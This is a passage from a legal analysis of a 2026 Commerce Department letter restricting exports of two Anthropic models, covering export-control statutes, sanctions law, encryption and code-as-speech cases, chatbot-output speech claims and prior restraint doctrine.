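The wording supports his position in one respect. The text on FindLaw lists notice to an individual exporter among the interim controls that Commerce may impose, so Congress clearly expected BIS to use letters here. However, it allows interim controls only for technology "identified pursuant to subsection (a)". Under that subsection, the President must run a regular process with Commerce, Defense, Energy, State and other agencies to identify technologies essential to national security. The agencies must consider whether other countries are developing the same technology, how a control would affect its development in the United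 States, and whether the control would limit its spread. The process must also "include a notice and comment period".

Commerce could not have held a comment period on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in the three days between their release and the letter. To satisfy the statute, it would have to point to an earlier decision that identified a broader class of technology that includes them. Commerce published a request for comments on emerging technologies after Congress passed the Act, but Akin Gump's *Commerce Gives Industry 30 Days to Provide Comments Regarding Possible Export Controls* explains that Commerce proposed no controls in that notice and only sought help drawing up criteria.

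In the 18 June letter that the Office of Rep. Liccardo published, the four House members asked whether Commerce had followed the interagency and public notice process and, if not, why it thought it could skip that process. They also asked whether Commerce would follow it if it meant to apply the control to other developers. For the notice requirement, they mistakenly cited the paragraph on levels of control instead of subsection (a).

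Kessler testified in July that such letters "don't necessarily go through the same kind of interagency process" as licences, S&P Global reported. This is the nearest thing to a public answer. It may explain why other departments did not review the letter, but not how anyone had identified the technology beforehand.

Under the export control statute, agencies collect comments when they identify a technology, and an interim control then fills the gap until BIS writes a full regulation. This answers the government's best argument, that an interim control is pointless if officials must first spend months collecting comments. The Act exempts export control decisions from most of the Administrative Procedure Act, but that does not remove this notice requirement, which is in the Act itself. Unless Commerce can show that the agencies identified the technology earlier, this ground probably fails.

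### The military-intelligence rule

Lutnick's other ground, section 744.22(b) of the regulations, requires no such process. BIS created the rule in January 2021 to keep American items away from foreign military intelligence. The rule now covers Belarus, Burma, Cambodia, China, Russia and Venezuela, plus a few others such as Iran and North Korea. BIS may tell a company that it needs a licence for "specific exports" if there is "an unacceptable risk of use in, or diversion to" military-intelligence uses or users in those countries.

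The part about uses covers only work on certain military items that are meant to support an intelligence service, and Lutnick pointed to no such work. The part about users is easier for the government because it covers any item that might reach a body such as Russia's GRU. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities gave BIS some factual basis for worrying about this.

A rule about ten or so countries could support a worldwide restriction only on the basis of the risk of diversion. A Russian agency could open an account through a front company in Paris, and Anthropic would see an ordinary French customer. The rule also applies to those countries' intelligence services "wherever located". Blocking Russian and Chinese addresses would therefore have left a gap, and the government can argue that only a broad restriction would close it.

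That argument is too broad. Almost any product could pass through a front company in almost any country, so if the possibility were enough, BIS could use a rule about military intelligence to require a licence for all of a company's foreign trade. The words "specific exports" suggest a narrower power. Just Security notes that earlier letters typically named particular trading partners, and Mayer Brown knows of no precedent for a worldwide licence requirement on these grounds.

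The order required a licence for every foreign customer, and under the rule BIS reviews applications "with a presumption of denial". Congress and BIS meant that presumption for Russian spies, but a hospital in Norway would have had to overcome it too. BIS could have written a narrower order, for example one that required licences only for customers in the named countries and companies with owners there, and required checks on new accounts that showed signs of being fronts.

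The same regulations arguably contained a better tool. They can control what Anthropic does for a customer, which avoids the question of whether anything was exported. The 2009 opinion warned cloud companies that even a service outside the export rules needs a licence if the provider knows it will directly assist certain missile or chemical and biological weapons work. BIS's *Expansion of Certain End-Use and End-User Controls* (2021) added restrictions on US persons' activities in connection with certain military-intelligence uses. But these controls depend on a link to a prohibited user or use, so they could hardly have taken the models away from everyone.

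### What Congress seems to have thought

On 12 January 2026, five months before the letter, the House voted 369 to 22 to pass the Remote Access Security Act, a bill to extend export controls to remote use. The bill would cover a foreign person's use of the internet or another network connection to access an item under US jurisdiction, according to the summary in Congress Docket's *Remote Access Security Act* (2025).

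Rozenshtein and Mayer Brown both see the House's passage of the bill as evidence that BIS does not already have the power. If foreign access over the internet were an export, the House would have had little reason to pass the bill. The inference is fair, but the vote is limited evidence. One chamber's vote in 2026 can't settle what both chambers meant in 2018, and legislators sometimes pass a bill to remove doubt about a power they think exists. The bill is better evidence of what people in the field assumed, and on that point it is consistent with the advisory opinions.

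The Senate has not passed the House bill. It went to the Banking Committee in January, where a companion bill from Senator David McCormick had been since December 2025. Both were still there in June. If the Senate doesn't act before the current Congress ends in early January 2027, both bills lapse.

Even if it became law, the Act would solve only some of the problems with the June letter. It would let BIS regulate a Canadian in Toronto who uses a model, but BIS would still need a valid reason to require a licence and would still have no power over the user in Ohio.

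### Emergency sanctions as another route

The government might have done better with the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), the statute behind most American sanctions. Once the President declares a national emergency over a foreign threat, IEEPA allows him to block a wide range of dealings in which foreigners have an interest. The Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC) usually administers these restrictions. They can cover services as well as goods, and OFAC's sanctions on Russia already cover some cloud services. BIS warned in 2009 that a cloud company might need OFAC's permission for some customers even when it didn't need an export licence.

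Using IEEPA avoids the argument about what an export is, but the Berman Amendment bars the President from using the statute to restrict trade in "informational materials" such as books and films. Legion argued in its complaint that the amendment also protects Fable.

A chatbot's answers are information, but OFAC has long limited the exemption to material that already exists, and a model writes its answer only when a customer asks. The government would argue that Anthropic sells a custom service, like a consultant. Anthropic or a customer would argue that a text can be informational even if it is new. Both positions are reasonable, but the second fits better with the exemption's purpose of protecting the free exchange of ideas across borders.

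The Harvard essay describes the exemption as a limit that IEEPA has and the export regulations lack. That is true of the military-intelligence rule but not of Lutnick's other ground, the emerging-technology power. Section 4817(b)(4) bars Commerce from using that power over anything the IEEPA exemptions describe. If Legion was right about the Berman Amendment, its argument would also have worked against part of the June letter, even though Lutnick did not rely on IEEPA.

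The Harvard essay considers Executive Order 13873, which declared an emergency over foreign adversaries' exploitation of weaknesses in American communications technology, but that order was written to deal with imports. OFAC also has no direct equivalent of an "is informed" letter. A President could declare a new emergency to cover AI models, which would at least be an open decision by an accountable person. It would work best against named countries or organisations, which are the normal targets of sanctions.

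### What Commerce has done since

Commerce could also add the weights of powerful models to the control list. Mayer Brown suggests a temporary category, 0Y521, with published technical thresholds that would apply to every developer. This would be fairer than a letter to one company and would give controls a stronger legal basis in the French engineer's case, but it would not make an API request from Toronto an export.

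Kessler told Congress in July that he expected more rules on the release of frontier models, though he also told a Republican member that he did not think more regulation "equates to more national security". The main rule that followed, BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), deals with chips and took effect on 19 November. It requires a licence to send advanced chips to overseas data centres that supply large amounts of computing power over the internet to companies headquartered in Macau or in countries under a US arms embargo, including China. It also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a higher risk of diversion, with an exception for American companies that meet reporting conditions.

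The design of this rule is some evidence against the theory behind the June letter. BIS wanted to stop Chinese companies from using American technology remotely, which is close to what it wanted from Anthropic. But Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that BIS did this by controlling chips according to their end use. The licence requirement applies when someone ships or transfers the hardware, and does not depend on treating each remote session as an export. BIS may have had practical reasons for this, since a few chip exporters are easier to supervise than millions of users. Still, an agency would also write the rule this way if it doubted that remote access alone counted as an export.

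The rule also treats diversion differently. BIS named five countries of particular concern and exempted many American-owned businesses there, whereas in June it had required a licence worldwide.

The same document formally rescinded the AI Diffusion Rule, which BIS had never enforced. This removed the Biden administration's general control on model weights from the regulations, and BIS did not replace it.

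## Is an AI model speech, and what did the encryption export cases decide?

Congress could fix the weak points in the Commerce Department's export theory by passing a new statute, but a statute could not fix a First Amendment violation. A company ordered to withdraw its model therefore has good reason to argue that the order suppressed speech. The closest precedents date from the 1990s, when programmers challenged export controls on encryption software. Two of them sued over an earlier version of the regulations that Commerce used against Anthropic.

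Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. Officials wanted to control the software because foreign governments, terrorists and drug traffickers could use it to hide messages from American intelligence. The programmers replied that they were publishing ideas. Both sides were partly right, because the same few pages of code could teach a reader how encryption works and make a computer encrypt messages.

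### Three lawsuits over encryption software

In 1994 Philip Karn asked the State Department whether its arms export rules covered Bruce Schneier's book *Applied Cryptography*, which prints the source code of several encryption programs. The department said they did not. Karn then asked about a disk containing the same source code, and the department classified it as a "defense article", on the same list as tanks and body armour.

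Judge Richey (1996), in *Karn v. US Dept. of State*, ruled for the government. He assumed without deciding that the disk contained speech, and in a footnote he described source code without a programmer's explanatory comments as merely a way of commanding a computer. The government controlled the disk because of what a foreign intelligence target could do with it, and did not object to any idea on it. He therefore applied the intermediate scrutiny that the Supreme Court had used in *United States v. O'Brien* (1968) to uphold a ban on burning draft cards.

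Karn argued that the control achieved nothing because foreigners could already get the code from the book or the internet. Richey refused to consider this argument, treating it as a disagreement with the President's foreign policy that a court should not examine. An appeals court sent the case back in 1997, after President Clinton had moved most encryption controls to the Commerce Department, and never ruled on Richey's First Amendment reasoning.

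Daniel Bernstein was more successful. As a doctoral student at Berkeley, he devised an encryption method called Snuffle and described it in an academic paper, in source code and in plain English instructions. The State Department at first told him he needed a licence to export any of them. His code took up fewer than four printed pages and could not encrypt anything as it stood, because he had left out a component called a hash function. He was partly making a political point about the export rules, which controlled encryption but not hash functions. Snuffle showed how easily a programmer could turn a hash function into an encryption method.

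In *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice* (1999), the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, ruled two to one for Bernstein. He had filed statements from cryptographers explaining that they use source code much as mathematicians use equations, and the government had offered no evidence against this. Judge Fletcher rejected the argument that code loses protection because it also makes a computer work. She pointed out that computers would soon respond to spoken commands, and that this should not give officials the power to license speech.

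Her holding was narrow. She held the rules unconstitutional because they let officials decide who could publish scientific work, with no real limit on their discretion and without the procedural safeguards the Supreme Court requires of a licensing system for speech. She did not decide whether object code, the version a computer runs, is expressive, and she said that much software surely is not. She also did not choose between intermediate and strict scrutiny.

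Judge Nelson dissented. He accepted that academics sometimes use source code to explain ideas, but thought that nearly everyone else wanted it for encrypting messages, which made exporting it more like conduct than speech. In September 1999 the full Ninth Circuit voted to rehear the case, and Chief Judge Hug's order in *Bernstein v. United States Department of Justice* (1999) also withdrew Fletcher's opinion.

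The third plaintiff, Peter Junger, was a law professor in Ohio who wanted to post encryption programs on the website for his course on computers and the law. The Commerce Department told him he could export a printed textbook chapter containing code, but would need a licence for an electronic copy if it included controlled software. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), Chief Judge Martin held for the Sixth Circuit that the First Amendment protects source code. He compared it to a musical score, which most people cannot read but musicians use to communicate.

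Martin thought the code's function should affect how far the government may regulate it, not whether it is speech. He applied intermediate scrutiny and, unlike Richey, expected the government to provide evidence that the harms were "real, not merely conjectural" and that its rule would reduce them. National security could outweigh Junger's interest in publishing, but the record did not yet settle whether it did.

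### How a rule change ended the fight

Martin could not resolve the case because Commerce had amended the rules in January 2000, while the appeal was pending. The new rule let people post publicly available encryption source code without a licence if they told the government where it was. This in effect exempted the academics, who were the most likely to win in court. Commerce kept its general licence requirement for encryption exports to countries other than Canada, with some exceptions.

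Martin sent Junger's case back for a lower court to consider the amended rules. The Ninth Circuit never issued a new decision in Bernstein's case because the rehearing became moot. The Supreme Court did not rule on any of the three disputes. Anthropic's customer similarly lost its chance of a ruling in 2026, when Commerce lifted the licence requirement a week after the customer sued.

These cases therefore have limited authority today. *Junger* binds federal trial courts in Kentucky, Michigan, Ohio and Tennessee. *Karn* is a trial court decision, which other judges may follow or ignore. *Bernstein* has the most detailed reasoning, and judges still quote it, but it binds no court, including those in San Francisco, where Anthropic would probably have sued. Courts disagree about how far *Junger* reaches. One federal court cited it with approval in *Green v. U.S. Department of Justice*, a challenge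 to a copyright law, while a court in Arizona found in *CDK Global v. Brnovich* that it did not control the dispute.

### DVDs and printed guns

The next important case concerned DeCSS, a program that removes the copy protection from DVDs. Eric Corley posted it on his hacker magazine's website, and film studios obtained an injunction under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act. In *Universal v. Corley* (2001), the Second Circuit upheld the injunction, including its ban on linking to other sites that offered the program.

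Newman accepted that the program was speech when one programmer gave it to another, since a trained person can learn something from code. But the statute restricted DeCSS because it could unlock a DVD, and he held that this capability was not speech. He applied intermediate scrutiny, and the studios won. *Corley* is the most useful of the older cases for a government that wants to withdraw software, because it shows that a court can call code speech and still order someone to take it off the internet.

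Defense Distributed, a Texas company, tested the same idea with files for printing plastic guns. In 2013 the State Department told it to take the files down, relying on the arms export rules that had covered Karn's disk. An appeals court declined in 2016 to suspend that demand while the company's lawsuit continued, without deciding whether the files were speech. The federal dispute ended in a settlement. *Is Code Protected Speech?* (2026), in the Richmond Journal of Law & Technology, recounts that New Jersey then sent the company its own demand. The state later made it a crime to give such files to residents who were not licensed gun manufacturers.

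The company lost again in February 2026. Judge Krause (2026), in *Defense Distributed v. Attorney General of New Jersey*, wrote for a unanimous Third Circuit panel that the First Amendment covers some code, but not "purely functional code" that nobody uses or intends to use for expression. She thought Martin's comparison with a musical score was misleading, because playing music is always expressive, whereas code can carry out a task without communicating anything. If every useful program were speech, a ban on ransomware would raise a constitutional problem.

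Krause told courts to consider in each case what kind of code is involved, how people use it, who is communicating with whom, what the code is for, and what it communicates. The company's complaint listed file formats and asserted that every file had artistic and political value, but did not explain which files could program a printer or what ideas the files conveyed. The company had declined the trial judge's offer to let it add this information.

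The Third Circuit confirmed that code can qualify for protection, but two other appeals courts had said so long before, and companies in the Third Circuit now have to prove for each use that their code qualifies. Bloomberg Law's *Ghost Gun Coding-as-Speech Loss Holds Line on Tech Regulation* (2026) therefore seems too optimistic in concluding that the ruling improved technology companies' chances of protection for their code.

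In its petition to the Supreme Court, Defense Distributed (2026) asked whether the First Amendment covers "communicative computer code without more". New Jersey at first chose not to respond, but the Court asked it to, and the state filed its opposition on 25 November (docket, *Defense Distributed v. Davenport*, 2026). If the justices take the case, they could give their first direct answer to a question Bernstein raised in the 1990s.

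### Source code and weights

An AI developer's strongest claim to protection is for the source code that people wrote to train and run its model, which researchers read and learn from. A rule against publishing a new training method would closely resemble the rule that Bernstein challenged. But withdrawal orders are rarely about this code. The June 2026 letter covered two finished models, and Anthropic could have posted an essay or a program explaining its methods without giving anyone access to the models.

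Weights are harder to classify because nobody wrote them. A training program adjusts billions of numbers until the model performs well, and a person can't read the resulting file as an argument or a method. Snuffle took fewer than four pages, while a model with 70 billion weights would fill 14 million pages at 5,000 numbers a page. Weights look more like object code than source code, and Fletcher did not decide whether object code is speech.

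A developer who publishes weights still has a serious argument that doing so is speech. Other researchers download the weights to study how the model works, check it for bias or retrain it for a new purpose. For them the file is scientific material, and the developer is sharing a result. *Corley* supports this argument because Newman did not insist on distinguishing source code from object code when one programmer was communicating with another.

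The government would answer, as Nelson did about encryption, that most people who download a model want to run it. Under the Third Circuit's approach, both sides could be right about different uses of the same file. The First Amendment might cover a laboratory that sends weights to a university for study, but not a company that installs the same weights to run its call centre. A court would need evidence of who received the weights and what they did with them.

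This argument helps developers such as Meta and DeepSeek far more than Anthropic. Anthropic kept the weights of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on servers under its control, so it communicated nothing to the public through the weights. It would have to base a speech claim on what the model produced or on the choices it made in shaping the model.

A digital music file, like a model's weights, is an unreadable string of numbers, and nobody doubts that the song is speech. But the file always plays what the musicians recorded, while a model's weights can generate an answer that no person has composed or seen before. The comparison therefore works only if the answers themselves are speech.

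### A developer's choices about how a model behaves

Developers shape how a model answers by writing guidelines, paying people to compare draft answers, and training the model to refuse certain requests or to discuss a subject in a certain way. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), a case about Texas and Florida laws limiting how social media companies moderate posts, the Supreme Court gave some support to the idea that shaping answers this way is expression.

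The Court sent both cases back without a final ruling on the laws. But Justice Kagan wrote for the majority that a company engages in expression when it applies its own standards to choose and arrange the posts in a feed. The selection is the company's even though other people wrote the posts, just as the selection in an anthology is the editor's. A developer could make the same argument about a model it trained to follow its written principles.

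The comparison is imperfect. Kagan expressly did not address feeds whose algorithms respond only to users' behaviour and apply no standards of the company's own. In a separate opinion, Justice Barrett went further and asked whether a person with First Amendment rights has made an expressive choice at all when a company lets a language model decide what counts as "hateful". An AI developer sets general aims for a model and does not know what it will tell a particular user. But Facebook's employees also do not read each post before the algorithm places it in a feed.

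The strength of this claim should depend on what the order does. If officials withdrew a model because it criticised the President, or demanded different answers about abortion as a condition of its return, they would be directly attacking the developer's editorial decisions. The June letter did neither. Officials were worried about answers that got past Anthropic's safeguards, and Anthropic can hardly claim an exploit as its own message when it had built classifiers to stop the model from producing one. Its claim would be stronger for the millions of ordinary answers that the order also stopped.

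### Answers that no person composed

In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a dispute between private parties, a court came close to deciding whether a chatbot's answers are speech. A 14-year-old boy in Florida had killed himself after months of conversation with characters on the Character.AI app, and his mother sued Character Technologies and Google. According to George Mason University's *Interactive AI Chatbot Liability* (2026), Character Technologies moved to dismiss the case on the grounds that courts had thrown out similar suits over music, films, television and video games, and that this one would also restrict the public's right to receive protected speech.

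In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway refused to dismiss the main claims, writing that she was "not prepared to hold" that the model's output was speech "at this stage". The company had compared chatbots to several protected media, but she wanted to know how they were alike. Video games, for instance, are protected because they communicate ideas through characters, dialogue and plot. The company had not explained why words that a language model strings together do the same.

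In his commentary on the ruling, *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, law professor Goldman stresses the words "at this stage" and describes Judge Conway as visibly uncomfortable with the question. Conway did not hold that chatbot output is unprotected, although the Tech Justice Law Project, which helped represent the mother, summarised the decision that way. The companies settled in January 2026, before an appeals court could review her reasoning.

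The University of Colorado's technology law clinic, TLPC, argued against First Amendment protection in a brief supporting the mother. The clinic argued that a language model produces text by applying statistics to its training data, without intending to express anything. Copyright law already denies protection to works with no human author, and the clinic wanted the same rule for the First Amendment. It warned that protecting model output would make it hard for judges and legislators to deal with harms specific to these systems.

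The copyright comparison is weak because copyright exists to reward authors. Nobody owns the copyright in *Hamlet*, but a state that banned the play would still violate the First Amendment. The point about intention is stronger, since the law usually protects people who have something to communicate. Supporters of protection reply that the user often supplies the intention, for example by asking a model to turn rough notes into a letter to a newspaper, and that readers can learn from a text whatever its origin. The free speech group FIRE, in its *Proposed Amicus Brief in Support of Appeal* (2025), called AI a pervasive tool for communicating, finding information and creating knowledge.

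Even if outputs in general are speech, some may not be. Krause cited decisions that treat aeronautical charts as products although they convey information, and contrasted them with a guide to mushrooms, which is protected as thought and expression. A pilot relies on a chart much as he relies on a compass. A chatbot's essay on the causes of the First World War resembles the mushroom guide, while coordinates that it sends straight to a drone look a lot like the chart.

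Newman's reasoning suggests a similar division. He held that a programmer's commands to a computer are not speech, because no human mind has to consider them. By that reasoning, if a model working as an agent breaks into a server, its commands would not be speech. The scripts in Amazon's test are harder to classify. Fable wrote patches that a researcher could read and learn from, and the researchers then adapted them to run on a machine.

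### The user's right to receive information

A company can avoid some of the dispute over who is speaking by relying on its users' First Amendment rights. The leading case is *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965). Congress had told the Post Office to hold foreign mail that it considered "communist political propaganda" until the addressee returned a card asking for it. The Supreme Court struck the law down because of its effect on Americans who wanted to read the mail, so it did not matter whether the foreign publishers had First Amendment rights.

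The right to receive speech fits an AI model quite well. Conway noted that a chatbot is not a person and has no constitutional rights, but she allowed Character Technologies to assert its users' rights, much as an earlier court had let a beer seller challenge a law on behalf of young male customers. She still required the company to show that what users received was speech. The propaganda in *Lamont* had human authors, so the case does not settle whether people have a right to receive text that no human wrote.

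Users' claims would depend on their citizenship and location. The First Amendment protects an American in Ohio and a Canadian student living in Boston, but it generally gives no rights to a foreign citizen in Toronto, as the Court confirmed in a 2020 case about foreign aid groups. The company may still object to losing its foreign audience. Fletcher wrote that Bernstein's own right to speak was at stake, and that the government could not seriously argue otherwise merely because his listeners were abroad.

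The government would point out that the June letter left Anthropic free to serve Americans, whereas in *Lamont* officials interfered with Americans' mail on purpose. That argument is weaker if the officials behind the letter wanted everyone cut off and knew that Anthropic could not separate Americans from its other users. The right to receive information also has limits. In *Kleindienst v. Mandel* (1972), professors wanted to hear a Belgian Marxist whom the government had refused to admit, and the Court ruled against them because officials had given a legitimate reason for excluding him.

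### The argument that a model is a product

The main alternative is to treat a model as a product, since a company designs it, tests it, sells access to it and can correct its faults. On this view, a withdrawal order is a recall, like one for a car with faulty brakes, and working with words gives the model no special status. Bloomberg Law's *AI Chatbot Suits Open New Frontier in Debate Over Online Speech* describes a similar approach to lawsuits in the AI LEAD Act, a bill from Senators Durbin and Hawley that would apply product liability law to AI systems.

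In *Arcara v. Cloud Books* (1986), officials closed a bookshop because people were using it for prostitution. The Supreme Court saw no First Amendment issue, since the reason for the closure had nothing to do with books. A government could cite the case to argue that it is likewise closing a service because people use it to break into computers.

Conway accepted part of this argument in *Garcia*. As quoted in Reason's *AI, Free Speech, and Duty*, she treated the app as a product when a claim was about faults in the app itself, but not when it was about the "ideas or expressions" that users found there. A missing age check is a fault in the app, while a character's opinion about death is an idea, even if it is dangerous for a child to hear. The Reason article approves of the distinction but says it undermines her caution about speech, because the distinction refers to chatbot output as expression.

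Calling something a product does little to settle whether it is speech, since newspapers and films are products too. *Code as Speech*, an article about the encryption cases, makes this point using intellectual property law, under which a program can be copyrighted like a book and patented like a machine. Fletcher made a similar argument, joking that the justices in the draft card case would have begun by asking whether the burning card kept O'Brien warm if usefulness were enough to defeat a speech claim.

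AEI's *Suicides, Settlements, and Unresolved Chatbot Issues* notes that lawyers disagree about whether a chatbot is a product or a service that delivers speech, and argues that the First Amendment protects its output. If calling a chatbot a product could remove that protection, officials could withdraw a model because of its political output and describe the problem as a design fault. To prevent this, judges would have to examine why the government ordered the withdrawal.

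The product argument is strongest here in the June dispute. A classifier that fails to recognise a request for hacking help is a faulty component, and the government can say so without objecting to any idea. But the order removed the whole model, including its use for translation, research and political writing, so unlike a car recall, it also stopped people from using the product to read and write.

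### How strictly a court would examine the order

If a model is only a product, a court would apply the lenient test it applies to ordinary economic rules. Richey used that test for Karn's separate due process claim and found it rational to control a disk but not a book, because typing or scanning the printed code took more time and effort. Almost any order based on a real security concern would pass, though the company could still win on statutory or procedural grounds.

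If a model is both expressive and functional, and the government objects to what it can do, courts will probably apply intermediate scrutiny. The Supreme Court used this test in *TikTok v. Garland* (2025), the closest it has come to ruling on the withdrawal of a popular online service. Congress had barred American companies from distributing or hosting TikTok unless its Chinese owner, ByteDance, sold it. The Court assumed, without deciding, that the law burdened speech. It upheld the law because China might use the app to collect sensitive data about 170 million American users, a concern that did not depend on the content of any video.

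Intermediate scrutiny seems to offer little protection against such orders. The government won under it in *Karn* and *TikTok*, the film studios won in *Corley*, and the appeals court in *Junger* sent the question back to the lower court. Still, the June letter would have been harder to defend than the TikTok law. In *TikTok*, the justices deferred to predictions by Congress, which had legislated after years of concern and failed negotiations. A Cabinet secretary wrote the June letter within three days of the models' release and gave no facts about the threat.

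A judge who followed Martin would ask for those facts. Anthropic's finding that weaker models could reproduce the same exploit would then matter, because withdrawing Fable would do little good if attackers could get equal help elsewhere. A judge who followed Richey would not consider that finding, just as Richey declined to consider that Karn's code was already available abroad. Whether the judge considers such evidence could affect the result more than the name of the test.

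Strict scrutiny would apply if the government withdrew a model because of what its answers communicate. Officials concerned about hacking have a fairly good argument that they are not targeting communication, since exploit code does its damage when a computer runs it, whether or not anyone understands it. That argument fails for nerve agent instructions, which are dangerous only because a person can learn from them. An order based on that danger targets content, even if the government has an excellent reason for it.

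The government can win such a case. In *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), the Supreme Court upheld a ban on giving terrorist groups training and expert advice, even though it accepted that the ban restricted speech because of its content and had to meet a stricter test than intermediate scrutiny. But the ban covered only help given to named organisations. An order withdrawing a general-purpose model from everyone to stop a few people from learning one thing would be very hard to defend as narrowly tailored.

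## Would a withdrawal order count as a prior restraint?

The government often wins under intermediate scrutiny, so a company that wanted to redeploy its model would try to show that the withdrawal order was a prior restraint. A prior restraint is an order or licensing rule that stops speech before it occurs, rather than penalising it afterwards. Judges presume that prior restraints are unconstitutional and have rarely allowed one on national security grounds. The June 2026 letter resembled a prior restraint because Anthropic needed a licence to continue and faced prosecution if it didn't get one but continued anyway. But the cases that define the term are about newspapers, films, park permits and adult bookshops, and several of them favour the government.

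### Why judges distrust advance bans

In 1927 a Minneapolis weekly called *The Saturday Press* accused the police chief of illicit dealings with gangsters and accused other officials of failing to act. Minnesota law let officials shut down a "malicious, scandalous and defamatory" newspaper as a public nuisance, and after nine issues the county attorney sued to shut the paper down. The judge permanently barred the owners from publishing any paper of that kind, and they could be jailed if they disobeyed.

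The Supreme Court struck the law down five to four in *Near v. Minnesota* (1931). Chief Justice Hughes judged the law by its "operation and effect", so Minnesota could not save it by describing the newspaper as a nuisance business. He also objected that the owners would have to satisfy a judge about the character of any new paper before they could safely print it. Officials who thought the articles were false could still sue for libel. Hughes allowed a few exceptions, such as obscenity, incitement to violence and, in wartime, the sailing dates of troopships.

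Forty years later the government asked courts to stop the *New York Times* and the *Washington Post* from publishing a classified history of the Vietnam War. The Supreme Court ruled for the newspapers, six to three, in *New York Times Co. v. United States* (1971), known as the Pentagon Papers case. The three-paragraph joint opinion holds only that the government had not met its heavy burden. All nine justices wrote separately, and those in the majority disagreed about what would have met that burden.

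Justices Black and Douglas would not have accepted any showing of harm as enough to justify stopping publication. Before a court issued even a temporary order, Justice Brennan wanted proof that publication would "inevitably, directly, and immediately" cause something comparable to the loss of a troopship at sea. Justice Stewart believed the government was right to want some of the documents kept secret, but he voted against it because he could not say that disclosure would "surely" cause direct, immediate and irreparable damage.

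Justices White and Marshall put more weight on Congress. White noted that no statute authorised the injunctions and left open whether a suitably limited statute could. Marshall pointed out that Congress had refused to give the President this power. Justice Harlan, in dissent, would have asked little more than whether the head of the relevant department had personally decided that disclosure would do irreparable harm.

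On the public record, the June letter would fail both Brennan's test and Stewart's. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick relied on an "unacceptable risk" that the models would reach foreign military intelligence, and Brennan rejected predictions that something "could" or "might" happen. White's opinion helps the government more because Lutnick cited a statute, though it is doubtful that the statute covered what he did. White also observed in a footnote that federal agencies routinely order businesses to stop unfair practices and that these orders often limit what the businesses may say, but he distinguished those businesses from the press. The government would argue that a company selling access to software should be treated like those businesses.

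### The hydrogen bomb article

The government did better in *United States v. Progressive, Inc.* (1979), when it tried to stop a political magazine from printing Howard Morland's article on how hydrogen bombs work. The magazine argued that the information was already public. Judge Warren disagreed because the article contained concepts he could not find elsewhere. He also gave weight to Morland's skill in recognising which public facts mattered and fitting them together.

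Warren accepted that nobody could build a hydrogen bomb in a basement, but he worried that the article might help a medium-sized country avoid dead ends and get a bomb sooner. He reasoned that wrongly silencing the magazine would seriously damage press freedom, but wrongly allowing publication might contribute to a nuclear war. He blocked the technical passages while the case continued, and wrote that, as far as he knew, no American court had done this before.

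This reasoning fits AI models fairly well, because a capable model can also collect scattered public facts, pick out the ones that matter and save its user months of work. Under Warren's approach, a developer could not win just by showing that each fact was already public. But Warren had much more to rely on than has been made public in Anthropic's case. The Atomic Energy Act expressly prohibited disclosing data on nuclear weapons design when there was reason to believe the disclosure would harm the United States. Warren had also read sworn statements from experts on both sides, including the physicist Hans Bethe, who supported the government.

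No appeals court ruled on Warren's decision. According to the First Amendment Encyclopedia's *United States v. Progressive Inc*, the government abandoned the case after other newspapers published the secret information, and Morland's article appeared in November 1979. The injunction had stopped one magazine but not the others who had worked out or obtained the same facts. A government that tried to withdraw an open-weight model would have this problem from the start, because other people would already have copies of the weights.

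### When the government may license speech

A licensing rule can be a prior restraint even if officials approve nearly every application, because the speaker has to wait for permission. The Supreme Court allows some licensing, under conditions that depend on what the officials are examining.

They are strictest where officials judge content. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a cinema owner had shown a film without first submitting it to the state's censorship board. The board would have approved it, but Maryland convicted him anyway. The Supreme Court reversed the conviction and required three safeguards in any such system:

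- The censor must go to court, and must prove there that the First Amendment does not protect the film.
- Until the court rules, the censor may hold the film back only for a short, fixed period and only to preserve the status quo.
- The court must decide promptly.

In *City of Lakewood v. Plain Dealer* (1988), the Supreme Court considered an Ohio city's law that let the mayor decide which newspapers could put vending racks on public property and add any terms he thought necessary and reasonable. The Court held that such broad discretion was itself a danger, because a mayor could refuse a critical newspaper and give some other reason, and an editor who knew this might soften the criticism. The newspaper could therefore challenge the law without first applying for a permit.

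Justice Brennan limited the *Lakewood* rule to licences closely connected with expression. A building permit would not normally qualify, although he acknowledged that officials could misuse one against an unpopular newspaper that wanted a new printing plant. The government would argue that an export licence is like a building permit, because most export rules cover items like machine tools and chips. Anthropic would reply that Lutnick wrote a new requirement for two named models, both of which produce text, rather than applying a general rule.

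*Thomas v. Chicago Park District* (2002) applied the least demanding standard of these cases. Chicago required a permit for any park event with more than 50 people, and a group that wanted to hold rallies for legalising marijuana objected. Justice Scalia wrote for a unanimous Court that the *Freedman* safeguards did not apply because park officials were managing the use of space, not reviewing what speakers would say. The city needed only adequate standards for its officials and effective review by a court, and it had both. Its rules listed thirteen grounds for refusing a permit, required a decision within 28 days and reasons for any refusal, and allowed an appeal.

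### The argument for calling it a prior restraint

A developer would need to establish four premises:

1. The model's answers are speech, or users have a right to receive them.
2. The order stops answers that the model has not yet given.
3. An official imposed the ban before any court had found an answer unlawful.
4. The ban concerns expression, and does not merely affect it as a side effect of controlling something else.

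The first of these, covered in the previous section, remains unsettled. The second and third are hard to dispute in the June case. Fable's answers for 13 June did not exist when Lutnick's letter arrived on 12 June, and on the government's reading of the letter, Anthropic would have broken the rule by sending a French customer even a recipe.

EFF, a digital rights group that fought the encryption controls in the 1990s, objects to the order on similar grounds. It argues that the public needs software tools such as language models to communicate freely, and that export controls are especially suspect when officials impose them "without clear and fair standards".

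A federal judge in San Francisco accepted a related argument in 2020, after the Commerce Department ordered American companies to stop supporting the Chinese messaging app WeChat. Judge Beeler suspended the order before it took effect and compared it to a prior restraint because many Chinese Americans had no real substitute for the app. Her ruling was preliminary, and the government dropped the ban before an appeals court decided the case. Fable's users had more alternatives than WeChat's, including Anthropic's other models.

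### Closing a bookshop

The fourth premise is the most vulnerable, because the Supreme Court has twice allowed governments to shut down businesses that sold books.

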